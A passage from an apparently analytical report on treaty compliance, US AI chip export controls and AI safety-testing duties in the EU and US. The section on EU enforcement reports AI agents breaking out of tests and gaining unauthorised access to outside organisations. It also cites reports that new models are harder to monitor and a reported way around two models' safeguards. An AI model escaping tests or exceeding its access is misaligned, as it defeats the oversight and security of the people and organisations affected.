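The American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty doesn't fit the proposition either, because the United States had not been hiding anything. It left after Russia refused to relax the treaty's limits. The INF case fits even less well, because Russia stayed in the treaty after its alleged breach came to light, while the United States, which had accused it, left.

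Withdrawal also frees the other parties, which explains these misfits. In the worked game, both states earn less once cooperation ends, so neither should ever leave. A real government will leave only if it expects to do better outside the agreement. The United States had some reason to expect this in 2001, when Putin said that its decision to withdraw did not threaten Russia's security because Russian missiles could penetrate any defence. If Russia had left the INF Treaty, it would have released the United States at once. By denying its breach, Russia delayed that release for about five years after the first public accusation.

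The proposition would therefore be more accurate if it said that governments leave agreements when they value their own freedom more than the other side's restraint, whether or not they have been caught breaching them. Six cases are too few to confirm this version, especially since it was partly fitted to them. Governments can also reinterpret limits that are not vaguely worded, as the United States did with the non-binding missile guidelines in 2020.

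### Undiscovered breaches and hostile witnesses

Known cases make hiding a breach look less successful than it is, because they leave out every breach that nobody found. Suppose ten governments each hide a violation, and each has a 5 per cent chance of exposure every year. After 20 years, about six will have been exposed, and a researcher would count the other four as compliant. Large programmes are also more likely to be exposed, because they employ more people who might defect.

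Many accusations come from rivals, which have their own reasons for making them. The State Department's first compliance reports covered only Soviet violations, according to New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance*. The 1984 report was right about the biological programme. It also accused the Soviet Union of involvement in toxin warfare, a charge that independent scientists later disputed.

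The 2025 edition of the US State Department's compliance report separates violations from "compliance concerns", where the facts or the law remain uncertain. It concludes that Russia still has an offensive biological programme, which it "absorbed, not dismantled", but lists China's research on toxins only as a concern. It also finds that the United States met all its obligations in 2024, and treats the American decision to withhold data and inspections under the New START nuclear treaty as a lawful response to Russian violations. That may be correct, but the department was judging its own government. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticised an earlier edition for assigning blame with little evidence.

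A more recent accusation is even harder to assess. On 6 February 2026, one day after New START expired, the United States said that China had conducted a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. The 2025 compliance report had expressed concern about Chinese testing, but its unclassified version identified no new issues. *US accuses China of secret nuclear test* (Hansler and Atwood, 2026) reports that the organisation that monitors nuclear tests detected nothing consistent with one that day. The organisation's system can detect explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, so it could have missed a smaller one.

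American officials later cited a magnitude 2.75 event that a monitoring station in Kazakhstan recorded, and called it a probable explosion. China denied the test and called the accusation a pretext for new American testing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026). China's moratorium on testing is a political commitment. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would provide further ways to investigate if it entered into force, but neither China nor the United States has ratified it.

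## AI export controls observed since 2022

In October 2022 the United States began restricting sales of the most advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports, imposed the controls by amending its own regulations and revised them a year later (BIS 2023). The United States also claims authority over many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so a chip made in Taiwan for a buyer in Singapore may need an American licence. Companies that ignore this requirement break American law, but no treaty obliges other governments to stop them.

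The controls on chipmaking machines depend on the Netherlands and Japan because companies there make some of the most important ones. The United States reached an understanding with both governments in January 2023, but the three never published its terms. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of equipment that July, and the Netherlands did the same in September for some of the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon. Each government acted under its own law. The understanding is at most a political commitment, and outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has kept it without knowing its terms. The Wassenaar Arrangement is also non-binding, so it could not have provided a firmer commitment.

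The Match Act, a bill in Congress, would require allies such as Japan and the Netherlands to more closely match American limits on selling chipmaking machines to China, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). Senators have added it to the annual defence bill. An American statute cannot bind the Dutch government, so the bill would have to work by pressuring allies.

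National controls lose their effect when the government that wrote them relaxes them or when companies get around them. No international rule requires these controls, so a government that relaxes its own is not evading one. Companies can breach the controls by smuggling chips, or evade them by finding a lawful route to the same computing power. The Chinese government, which has complained about the controls to the WTO, never accepted them and so has no commitment of its own to evade.

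### How Washington has used its discretion

American policy has changed direction several times since 2022.

| Date | Decision | Effect on foreign access |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 and October 2023 | BIS restricts advanced chips and chipmaking machines for China, then revises the limits | Tighter |
| January 2025 | BIS adopts worldwide licensing for chips and a control on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model | Tighter on paper, but BIS never enforced it |
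| April 2025 | BIS requires a licence to sell China Nvidia's H20 chip | Tighter |
| July and August 2025 | The government promises H20 licences, then asks for 15% of the revenue | Looser |
| December 2025 and January 2026 | The government allows case-by-case licences for Nvidia's H200 chip and takes 25% | Looser |
| June 2026 | The government orders Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two AI models | Tighter |
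| November 2026 | BIS restricts the rental of computing power to Chinese companies and repeals the January 2025 rule | Tighter for rental, looser for model weights |

Nvidia designed the H20 to fit within the American limits. According to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*, the restricted H100 is between 3.3 and 6.69 times as fast, but the H20 has fast memory suited to running a finished model. The H20 resembles the 364-day guarantees that banks wrote under the Basel Accord, which were also shaped by a legal threshold. Whether Nvidia evaded the controls depends on their purpose. It did if BIS wanted to deny China any chip useful for advanced AI, but not if BIS wanted to leave trade below the threshold alone. In April 2025, BIS began requiring a licence for the H20 as well.

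Three months later the administration told Nvidia that it would grant the licences. *Nvidia, AMD to restart AI chip sales to China* (Hawkins, 2025) reports that American negotiators had insisted throughout trade talks with China that the H20 was not up for discussion. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then called the restrictions "a negotiating chip" that officials had used to seek rare-earth minerals from China. His remark could matter if a WTO panel ever hears China's complaint and follows the Russian transit case's reasoning on trade interests relabelled as security.

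In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from sales in China of Nvidia's H20 chip and AMD's comparable MI308. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which governs BIS's work, bars the government from charging for a licence application. Former officials told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that this made the payments legally doubtful. One of them, Kendler, called the legal authority "murky" even if the payments were side deals outside the licensing process.

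In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the H200. Agence France-Presse put this chip about 18 months behind Nvidia's best (*US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026). The government's share rose to 25 per cent, this time collected as a tariff. Mondaq (2026) explains that since 15 January 2026 the United States has charged 25 per cent on imports of chips in two narrow performance bands, with exemptions for uses such as American data centres and research. The H200 and AMD's MI325X fall within those bands. The licensing rule also requires a laboratory in the United States to test the chips before export, so chips made in Taiwan must enter the country, where the tariff applies, before they can go to China.

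This comes close to evasion by Buzas's definition, with the executive branch as the evader and a statute as the rule. The government collects money on licensed exports without charging for the licence. A court might accept that the tariff is lawful in its own right, but only Congress can amend the statute.

### The rule of January 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and read their memory at less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The H200 has the same TPP and better memory.

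An exporter that wants the more lenient review has to meet several conditions.

- Sales to China must not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from American customers.
- Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received.
- The sale must not break the existing bans on prohibited buyers and on military uses.
- The buyer must screen its own customers and keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely. The exporter must also list remote users based in, or owned from, eight places that include China, Russia and Iran.
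- An independent American laboratory must confirm the chips' performance, though it may test a sample of each batch.

Some of these conditions are easy to check. A company that has shipped 600,000 units at home can send at most 300,000 to China. Others give BIS a lot of discretion, because an official has to decide whether supply is "sufficient" and whether a buyer's screening is "rigorous". An application that meets every condition is reviewed, not automatically approved. BIS issued the rule without public comment, as the statute allows, and could reverse it the same way.

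The United States had done the same for drones, but in that case it departed from guidelines it shared with other governments. The presumption on chips was solely a US policy.

The January rule kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centres outside China and Macau. A Chinese company therefore had a better chance of a licence for a data centre in Beijing than for one in Malaysia.

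Congress has tried to limit this discretion. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill on chip exports by 42 votes to 2, despite White House opposition, according to Roll Call (2026). The bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would require the administration to notify lawmakers before such exports and let Congress block them, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026). Members of Congress have had less information than senators had in the ABM Treaty dispute, but the Export Control Reform Act entitles them to licensing information. Two senior Democrats invoked that right in December 2025 (Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks, 2025).

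### What the licence records contain

On 19 November 2026 the committee's Republican chairman, Brian Mast, used the same statute to publish the licence applications for Nvidia and AMD chips, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026). The data run from December 2025 to 11 May 2026. HeadTopics' German-language *US-Exportgenehmigungen* (2026) reports that companies applied to sell 3,444,160 chips to Chinese buyers and that BIS approved 879,868, about 26 per cent.

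A Turkish news report, *Brian Mast, Çin'e 879 binden fazla Nvidia ve AMD çip ihracatı onayını* (2026), gives the requests and approvals for four companies that the Pentagon lists as linked to the Chinese military.

| Buyer, with affiliates | Chips requested | Chips approved | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 948,950 | 75,000 | 8% |
| Tencent | 150,000 | 150,000 | 100% |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 43,000 | 100% |
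| BYD | 4,000 | 4,000 | 100% |
| All buyers | 3,444,160 | 879,868 | 26% |

The location of the data centres probably explains much of the difference between Alibaba and the others. HeadTopics reports that BIS refused applications from ByteDance and Alibaba for more than 1.1 million chips in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, where the presumption of denial still applied. Officials also seem to have capped the number of chips one supplier could sell to one buyer. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) lists several such approvals of about 75,000 chips, including Nvidia's sales to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent.

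The four listed companies account for 272,000 of the approved chips, or 31 per cent. Chris McGuire, a former American official, called that share "astonishing" and questioned whether the Commerce Department had seriously reviewed the security risks, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). However, only Tencent was on the Pentagon's list when BIS approved the sales, and the list restricts the Pentagon's purchases, not companies' exports. BIS could still have asked what the Pentagon knew about the other three.

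Critics also point to the intermediaries. Nearly all of Nvidia's applications listed the same two companies among the possible installers of the systems, and Mast calls both suspected fronts for chip smuggling. The New York Times found largely empty offices at their business addresses, according to HeadTopics. Empty offices justify an investigation but do not prove smuggling. Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as low in every application, though as the sellers they had an interest in doing so.

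The published records do not show how many chips reached China. BIS listed the approved orders as not shipped. Outlook India cites a Reuters report from May that about ten companies had permission to buy the H200 but none had received any. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, quotes Nvidia's reply to the committee's release that the licences came with "strict conditions and limited volumes". Nvidia also said it had since stopped shipping H200s to China. The Commerce Department said its licensing followed the January rule, which it described as adding significant security requirements. AMD said it complied with American export law.

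Beijing's own restrictions may explain the low number better than American licensing does. According to The Korea Times, Beijing at first resisted H200 imports and later let a few companies buy limited quantities, while promoting domestic chips. Nvidia took a $400 million charge for unsold stock in the first half of the year. If Beijing prevented most of the sales, the conditions in American licences have hardly been tested.

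BIS made a related point in 2021, after the same committee published 301 approved licences, worth almost $103 billion, for sales to the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC. BNN Bloomberg's *Huawei and SMIC Scored Billions in U.S. Licenses, Lawmakers Say* reports the agency's self-serving but correct warning that approvals alone are weak evidence of actual exports or of how well its policy works.

### Renting chips in a third country

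A company can use a chip without importing it by renting time in a foreign data centre, sending in its data and taking out the results. For years BIS told companies that its export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user (advice quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

A Chinese company that could not import an H100 could rent thousands of them in Malaysia. This relocation defeated the purpose of the controls, which was to limit the computing power available to Chinese AI developers. But the regulator had publicly confirmed that the gap existed, which makes it hard to accuse a company of exploiting it.

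The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) largely closed that gap. BIS released the rule for inspection on 16 November and put it into force three days later. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides large amounts of computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

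The threshold is 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s at 15,800 TPP each. The Vanguard USA (2026) cites a TechCrunch figure of about 750. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, 750 H100s would take more than ten years to perform the 10^26 FLOP that the Compute Treaty allows for a single model. The threshold is therefore enough for modest work but not for training a frontier AI model. WilmerHale notes that the January 2025 rule would have let companies export more than twice this amount in a low-volume order without a licence.

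The drafters tried to prevent some obvious workarounds. BIS adds together the capacity of data centres that share work over a network, so splitting it between connected sites does not avoid the limit. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule also applies to a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a Chinese company. It can also cover chips already installed abroad if the operator later starts renting them out above the threshold, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If a data centre will not provide enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of the forbidden use.

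The rule has two main exemptions. One covers systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops and social media companies. The same chips can also train a language model, so this exemption only works if someone checks how an operator uses them. The other covers recipients with an American headquarters or parent, if the supplier files monthly reports. It waives a separate requirement that exporters get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists a new licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies.

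BIS said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the rule and threatened them with import restrictions and tighter licensing. None of those countries agreed to the rule, so the United States is using access to its market and its chips to get cooperation that it would otherwise have had to negotiate in a treaty.

### Old rules with new meanings

The November rule also changed the meaning of an older one. Since before 2026, American regulations had required a licence for exports of advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in China. Many companies took "for" to mean "to". BIS now says the phrase always covered chips in a third country if a Chinese company bought them or remotely used more than half of the data centre's computing power. It told companies that had broken this requirement to report themselves.

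Unlike the American reinterpretations of the ABM Treaty and the missile guidelines, this reinterpretation made the rule stricter, and BIS applied it to past conduct. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's claims about earlier data centres significant but contestable. A company could cite the agency's advice on cloud computing in its defence and, unlike a foreign government facing an American reinterpretation, could take the dispute to an American court.

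BIS may also lack authority for parts of the new rule. WilmerHale points out that the agency had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its powers to cloud services, apparently because it thought it needed those powers. Congress had not passed the bill when BIS issued the rule. The agency can argue that it is regulating the chips and what happens to them after export, not the rental service.

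The rule formally repealed most of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the Biden administration's plan for licensing chips worldwide. BIS had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the plan and would replace it, but took 18 months to do so. The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* estimates that billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres used by Chinese AI companies in the meantime. The article also refers to reports that the Commerce Department had knowingly ignored smuggling. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the new rule and directed its release, which suggests that other parts of the government had lost patience with the department.

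The rule's timing makes its motive harder to judge. The administration issued it as Trump left for the meeting with Xi Jinping that produced the Shenzhen understanding on AI, and The Korea Times notes that he often makes threats over technology before such meetings. China may also see the rule as breaking the agreement the two governments reached in Busan in October 2025 to pause new tariffs and export controls. Paul Triolo, a technology policy adviser, said in September 2026 that Chinese officials regard any new controls as a violation of that agreement. Because the agreement is a political commitment, China cannot enforce it in court, but it could retaliate, for example by restricting rare earth exports.

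### The directive on two AI models

In June 2026 the American government used its discretion over AI models instead of chips when it ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order followed concern about a reported way around the models' safeguards. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone for 18 days because it could not verify its users' nationality in real time.

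The directive restricted allies as well as rivals. Its effect was much wider than its terms required because the company could not apply it narrowly. The episode raised questions about what evidence supported the restriction and how anyone could have it reviewed. China has no treaty that entitles it to chips, and European and Asian governments that rely on American models likewise have no treaty under which to object to such an order.

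### How many chips are smuggled

Smuggling breaks American law, however a company interprets the wording of the rules. In a House Intelligence Committee statement after a classified briefing, the Republican chairmen of two House committees accused China of using smuggling and remote access to catch up in AI. They gave no figures, and both favour tighter controls.

Licence records, customs data and investigations cover different parts of the problem. Licence records identify the intended buyers, the quantities and what the exporter told the government about the risks. They do not cover chips for which nobody sought a licence, and an approval does not show whether the chips were delivered or how the buyer used them.

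Customs data cover only declared goods. Investigators can use them to identify countries whose processor imports suddenly rise beyond what their data centres could plausibly use. But customs codes often group many kinds of equipment together, and smuggled goods may be falsely described or missing from the data. Customs data also exclude rented computing power, because it does not cross borders as goods. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia will require data centres to disclose their chip imports and power use, which would make it easier to compare declared imports with installed chips.

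Investigators can use invoices, messages and witnesses to establish who moved particular chips and sometimes why. Their cases are poor evidence of the total number smuggled, because the cases don't show what share of smuggling was detected. If investigators documented 20,000 smuggled chips in a year, the true figure would be 40,000 if they had found half of all smuggled chips, but 400,000 if they had found a twentieth.

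Independent estimates of chip smuggling have wide ranges. In 2025, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. They relied on press reports and other public evidence, and on assumptions about what those sources missed, so the median indicates only the order of magnitude. The estimate also predates the H200 licences.

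The comparison is rough, but in less than six months BIS approved about six times as many chips as the median estimate for a whole year of smuggling. Deliveries of the approved chips have been near zero, and if they stay there, smuggling and rental will matter more to China's computing power than American licensing decisions. Licensing will matter more than smuggling on the scale of 2024 if buyers receive most of those chips.

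### The argument over licensed sales

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, argued that AI systems around the world should be built on American technology. He called the controls a failure that had helped Huawei become Nvidia's main Chinese rival. The Trump administration also says the chips it allows China to buy are generations behind the latest ones. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* summarises the wider case that sales support American companies and may keep Chinese ones dependent on them. With a licensed sale, unlike a smuggled chip, the American government also knows who the buyer is and that the product has been tested.

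Opponents reply that the age of a chip matters less than how many chips a buyer can get. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, made this argument in a December 2025 letter to the Commerce Department. He wrote that total computing power would remain "the engine of progress", according to The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*. Press reports had attributed the H200 decision partly to Huawei's technical gains. Moolenaar alleged that those gains came from components shell companies had obtained illegally in Taiwan and South Korea, and that Huawei's next chip would be worse because it had to rely on Chinese factories. At a House hearing in January, lawmakers and expert witnesses all warned that more American chips could strengthen China's AI and its military, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new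 rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026).

The research firm TrendForce, cited by The Korea Times, expects Chinese suppliers to take nearly 80 per cent of China's AI server market in 2026, while the foreign share falls from 34 to 21 per cent. Huang could cite this as proof that the controls created a competitor. But Beijing was promoting self-sufficiency before the controls and still limits H200 purchases now that Washington allows them, so it would probably have favoured domestic chips anyway. Those limits also weaken the argument about dependence, since a government that rations American chips is unlikely to let its companies rely on them. The opponents' fear of a large gain in Chinese computing power is more plausible, but too few chips have shipped for it to have come true.

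Moolenaar proposed a compromise in July 2025, during the dispute over the H20. BIS would set its limit just above the best chip that China could make in quantity, and raise the limit as Chinese factories improved. American companies could then compete in China without selling it anything much better than it already had. A moving limit would also be harder to design chips around than the fixed threshold that Nvidia worked around with the H20. But BIS would have to keep estimating what Chinese factories can do, and the disagreement over Huawei's latest chip shows how easily an administration could choose the estimate that suited its trade policy.

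## Duties to test AI models for safety

Before releasing an AI model, a developer can test it by asking experts to try to make it help with a weapon, break into a network or get around its own restrictions. The European Union requires developers of the most capable models to test them, and Biometric Update also counts California law as a source of binding duties. The other commitments are a treaty that has not entered into force and several unenforceable promises.

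### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act's testing duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning capabilities strong enough to do serious harm across the European market. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, providers must evaluate these models with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Providers must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

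The Act is unclear about who must do the testing. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, said in November 2026 that providers of very capable models must use outside experts, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). But Article 55 does not mention outside experts, and recital 114, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, refers to "internal or independent external testing". A company that tested only in-house could therefore claim to have complied with the Act's wording.

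The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the cap in the invented Compute Treaty. Exceeding this threshold triggers duties but doesn't prohibit anything. Counting only pre-training compute, the trick used under the Compute Treaty, would probably fail here, because Article 51 counts the "cumulative" compute used for training, and recital 111 includes fine-tuning. The Commission can also designate a smaller model that has equivalent capabilities. A provider above the threshold can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission decides.

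A company cannot avoid the EU's AI Act by training a model abroad, because the Act applies to any model placed on the EU market. A provider that builds a model into its own product has usually placed it on the market too. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes an exemption for some purely internal uses, but the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. A company can still avoid the Act by keeping a model out of Europe altogether, even though an agent running the model on a server elsewhere could attack European computers.

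Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company sells a general-purpose model to the public and an army builds a targeting system with it, the Act does not cover the targeting system, but the company must still test the model. A model that a defence ministry trained solely for its own use would probably be exempt from the testing duties.

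Providers can show compliance by following a code of practice, which the Commission says will give them less paperwork and more legal certainty. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign has to show compliance another way. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025). Until then, a provider has a reason to present a new model as an update of an old one.

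### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, access models to run its own evaluations, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). In extreme cases the Commission can also restrict or recall a model, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

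The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies that month. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) gives the date as 29 August, but Borak (2026) reported on them on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The requests included questions about copyright, training data, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release.

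The requests followed several incidents in which AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of tests. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies told the Commission before the incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The AI Office later found that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relies on a Euronews report.

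On 6 November the Commission sent the two companies further questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which ones affected Europe and how the companies had changed their safety practices. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Virkkunen told journalists that information requests come first and that a formal investigation could follow. By late November the Commission had announced no fines over the incidents.

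Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers models that escape during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the issue as the first test of the rules. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and Biometric Update says all the incidents happened before the systems reached customers. The Commission can reply that Article 55 requires providers to manage risks from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. If the companies' side wins, the Act will not cover some of the most dangerous points in a model's development. The companies would not have evaded the Act, however, since nobody suggests that they staged the escapes to get around European law.

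The AI Office also depends heavily on what companies tell it. Virkkunen said companies had reported incidents but the Commission lacked an overall picture, partly because the companies do not always know what their agents are doing. The Commission learned of some cases from the press. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety before the office's powers took effect (*40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The Commission is building its own secure test environments. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, campaigners and researchers ask the EU to go further and verify companies' claims about their compute and test results.

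### Washington's offers to Brussels

The United States has repeatedly offered lower tariffs if the EU softens its technology rules. In November 2025, when the EU's steel and aluminium faced a 50 per cent tariff, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick offered a deal on the metals if the EU rolled those rules back, according to Reporter.gr's *ΗΠΑ προς ΕΕ*. In October 2026, a post by Penfrat (2026) quoted a Politico report that Washington had renewed its warning, this time seeking softer enforcement of the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large online platforms.

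InfoCom's *Διάλογος Βρυξελλών και Ουάσιγκτον για την εφαρμογή ψηφιακών κανόνων* (2026) summarises a report from spring 2026 in the German newspaper Handelsblatt that the EU and the United States were considering a joint body that would give Washington a say in how the EU applied its technology and competition rules to American companies. The EU would not have to amend any law, because the Commission already has discretion over enforcement. The Commission confirmed that it was discussing a technology dialogue but said its platform laws were not up for negotiation.

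AI was on the agenda when officials met in Washington in June. The State Department called for deregulation of AI and chips, while a Commission spokesman defended the EU's right to regulate any business on its territory, according to Mitk.am's *Բրյուսելը հակադարձում է Թրամփի տեխնոլոգիական սպառնալիքներին* (2026). None of the reported offers mentioned the AI Act's testing duties, so the evidence shows pressure on European technology law in general but no attempt to trade away those duties.

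If the Commission did agree to treat American AI companies leniently, it would be using a side arrangement to evade a law it is supposed to enforce. Such a deal would be difficult to prove, because a slow AI case could also result from ordinary caution. The Commission took almost two years to fine the social network X under a different law. Changing the law openly would be amendment, not evasion. The EU has already postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but it began enforcing the duties on general-purpose models on schedule.

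### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe's AI convention is a treaty, so it would bind governments directly. Parties would have to manage the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They would also have to require testing before an AI system is first used, but only "where appropriate", which leaves much to each government's judgment. The convention does not assign a court to settle disputes between parties.

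Governments would also have wide freedom on security. The convention does not cover national defence, and a party does not have to apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, though those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. A government would not need to point to a war or an emergency to use this exemption, as it would under GATT Article XXI.

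The convention covers public authorities and companies acting for them. For other companies, each party can apply the main principles and duties or take other measures that fit the convention's purpose. According to the Dutch Treaty Database, which records the choices of three signatories, Norway will apply the principles and duties to these companies, the EU will do so through the AI Act, and Ukraine has chosen "other appropriate measures". A government that chose Ukraine's option could rely on voluntary company promises and claim they were enough.

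The 21 signatories include the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but as of October 2026 only the EU had ratified the convention. According to the Council of Europe, the convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from its member states, followed by a three-month waiting period. The EU is not a member state, so at least four more signatories, including three member states, have to ratify. If the last required ratification came on 10 January 2027, the convention would enter into force on 1 May.

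### Voluntary testing in the United States

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks AI companies to let the government examine advanced models for up to 30 days before a wider release. The order focuses on models' ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. It gave officials 60 days to decide which models it covers, using classified tests. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the process could miss risks if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short.

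The requested period was 90 days in an earlier draft of the order. Trump delayed signing it after objections from the industry, including his former AI adviser David Sacks, and the final version cut the period to 30 days, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). The government also ruled out using the process to create a licensing or approval requirement, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Order Creates Voluntary AI Framework for Developers*.

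According to Goryachev's *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (2026), the White House discussed the finished framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in early August. A month later it was still confidential, and ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish it. Keeping the tests secret is reasonable, since a published list of weaknesses would help attackers. But if the framework's terms are also secret, outsiders cannot tell whether a company has kept to them.

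Companies may still feel they have to cooperate. About ten days after the order, the same government used its export powers to make Anthropic suspend access to two models. A developer that refuses a voluntary test might reasonably worry about a similar suspension.

In September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a further accord at the White House. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit reports that Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. The Brussels Times describes it as mainly self-regulation. A company that gave its auditor little access could say it had kept the accord, and the government could not take it to court.

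### The Shenzhen understanding

*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they reached an understanding on military AI when they met again in Shenzhen in November, but VOA notes that no written statement released after the talks included it.

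Bessent described the understanding differently within one interview, quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and later that no major operation should be launched without a human.

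These versions would permit very different things. Suppose a general orders an attack by 200 drones that choose their own targets. The attack satisfies Bessent's last version because a human launched it, but violates his first because no human took part in the decisions about targets. Either government could adopt the narrower version later, since no written text would contradict it. The understanding also doesn't require tests of whether a human can control the system.

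### Attempts at binding rules

Negotiators at United Nations talks in Geneva have spent years discussing weapons that select and attack targets without human control. The talks take place under a convention on conventional weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Before the November 2026 conference, Brazil and six other countries proposed starting negotiations on rules for such weapons. The conference agreed only to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*. Campaigners blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language and said most countries supported work on a treaty.

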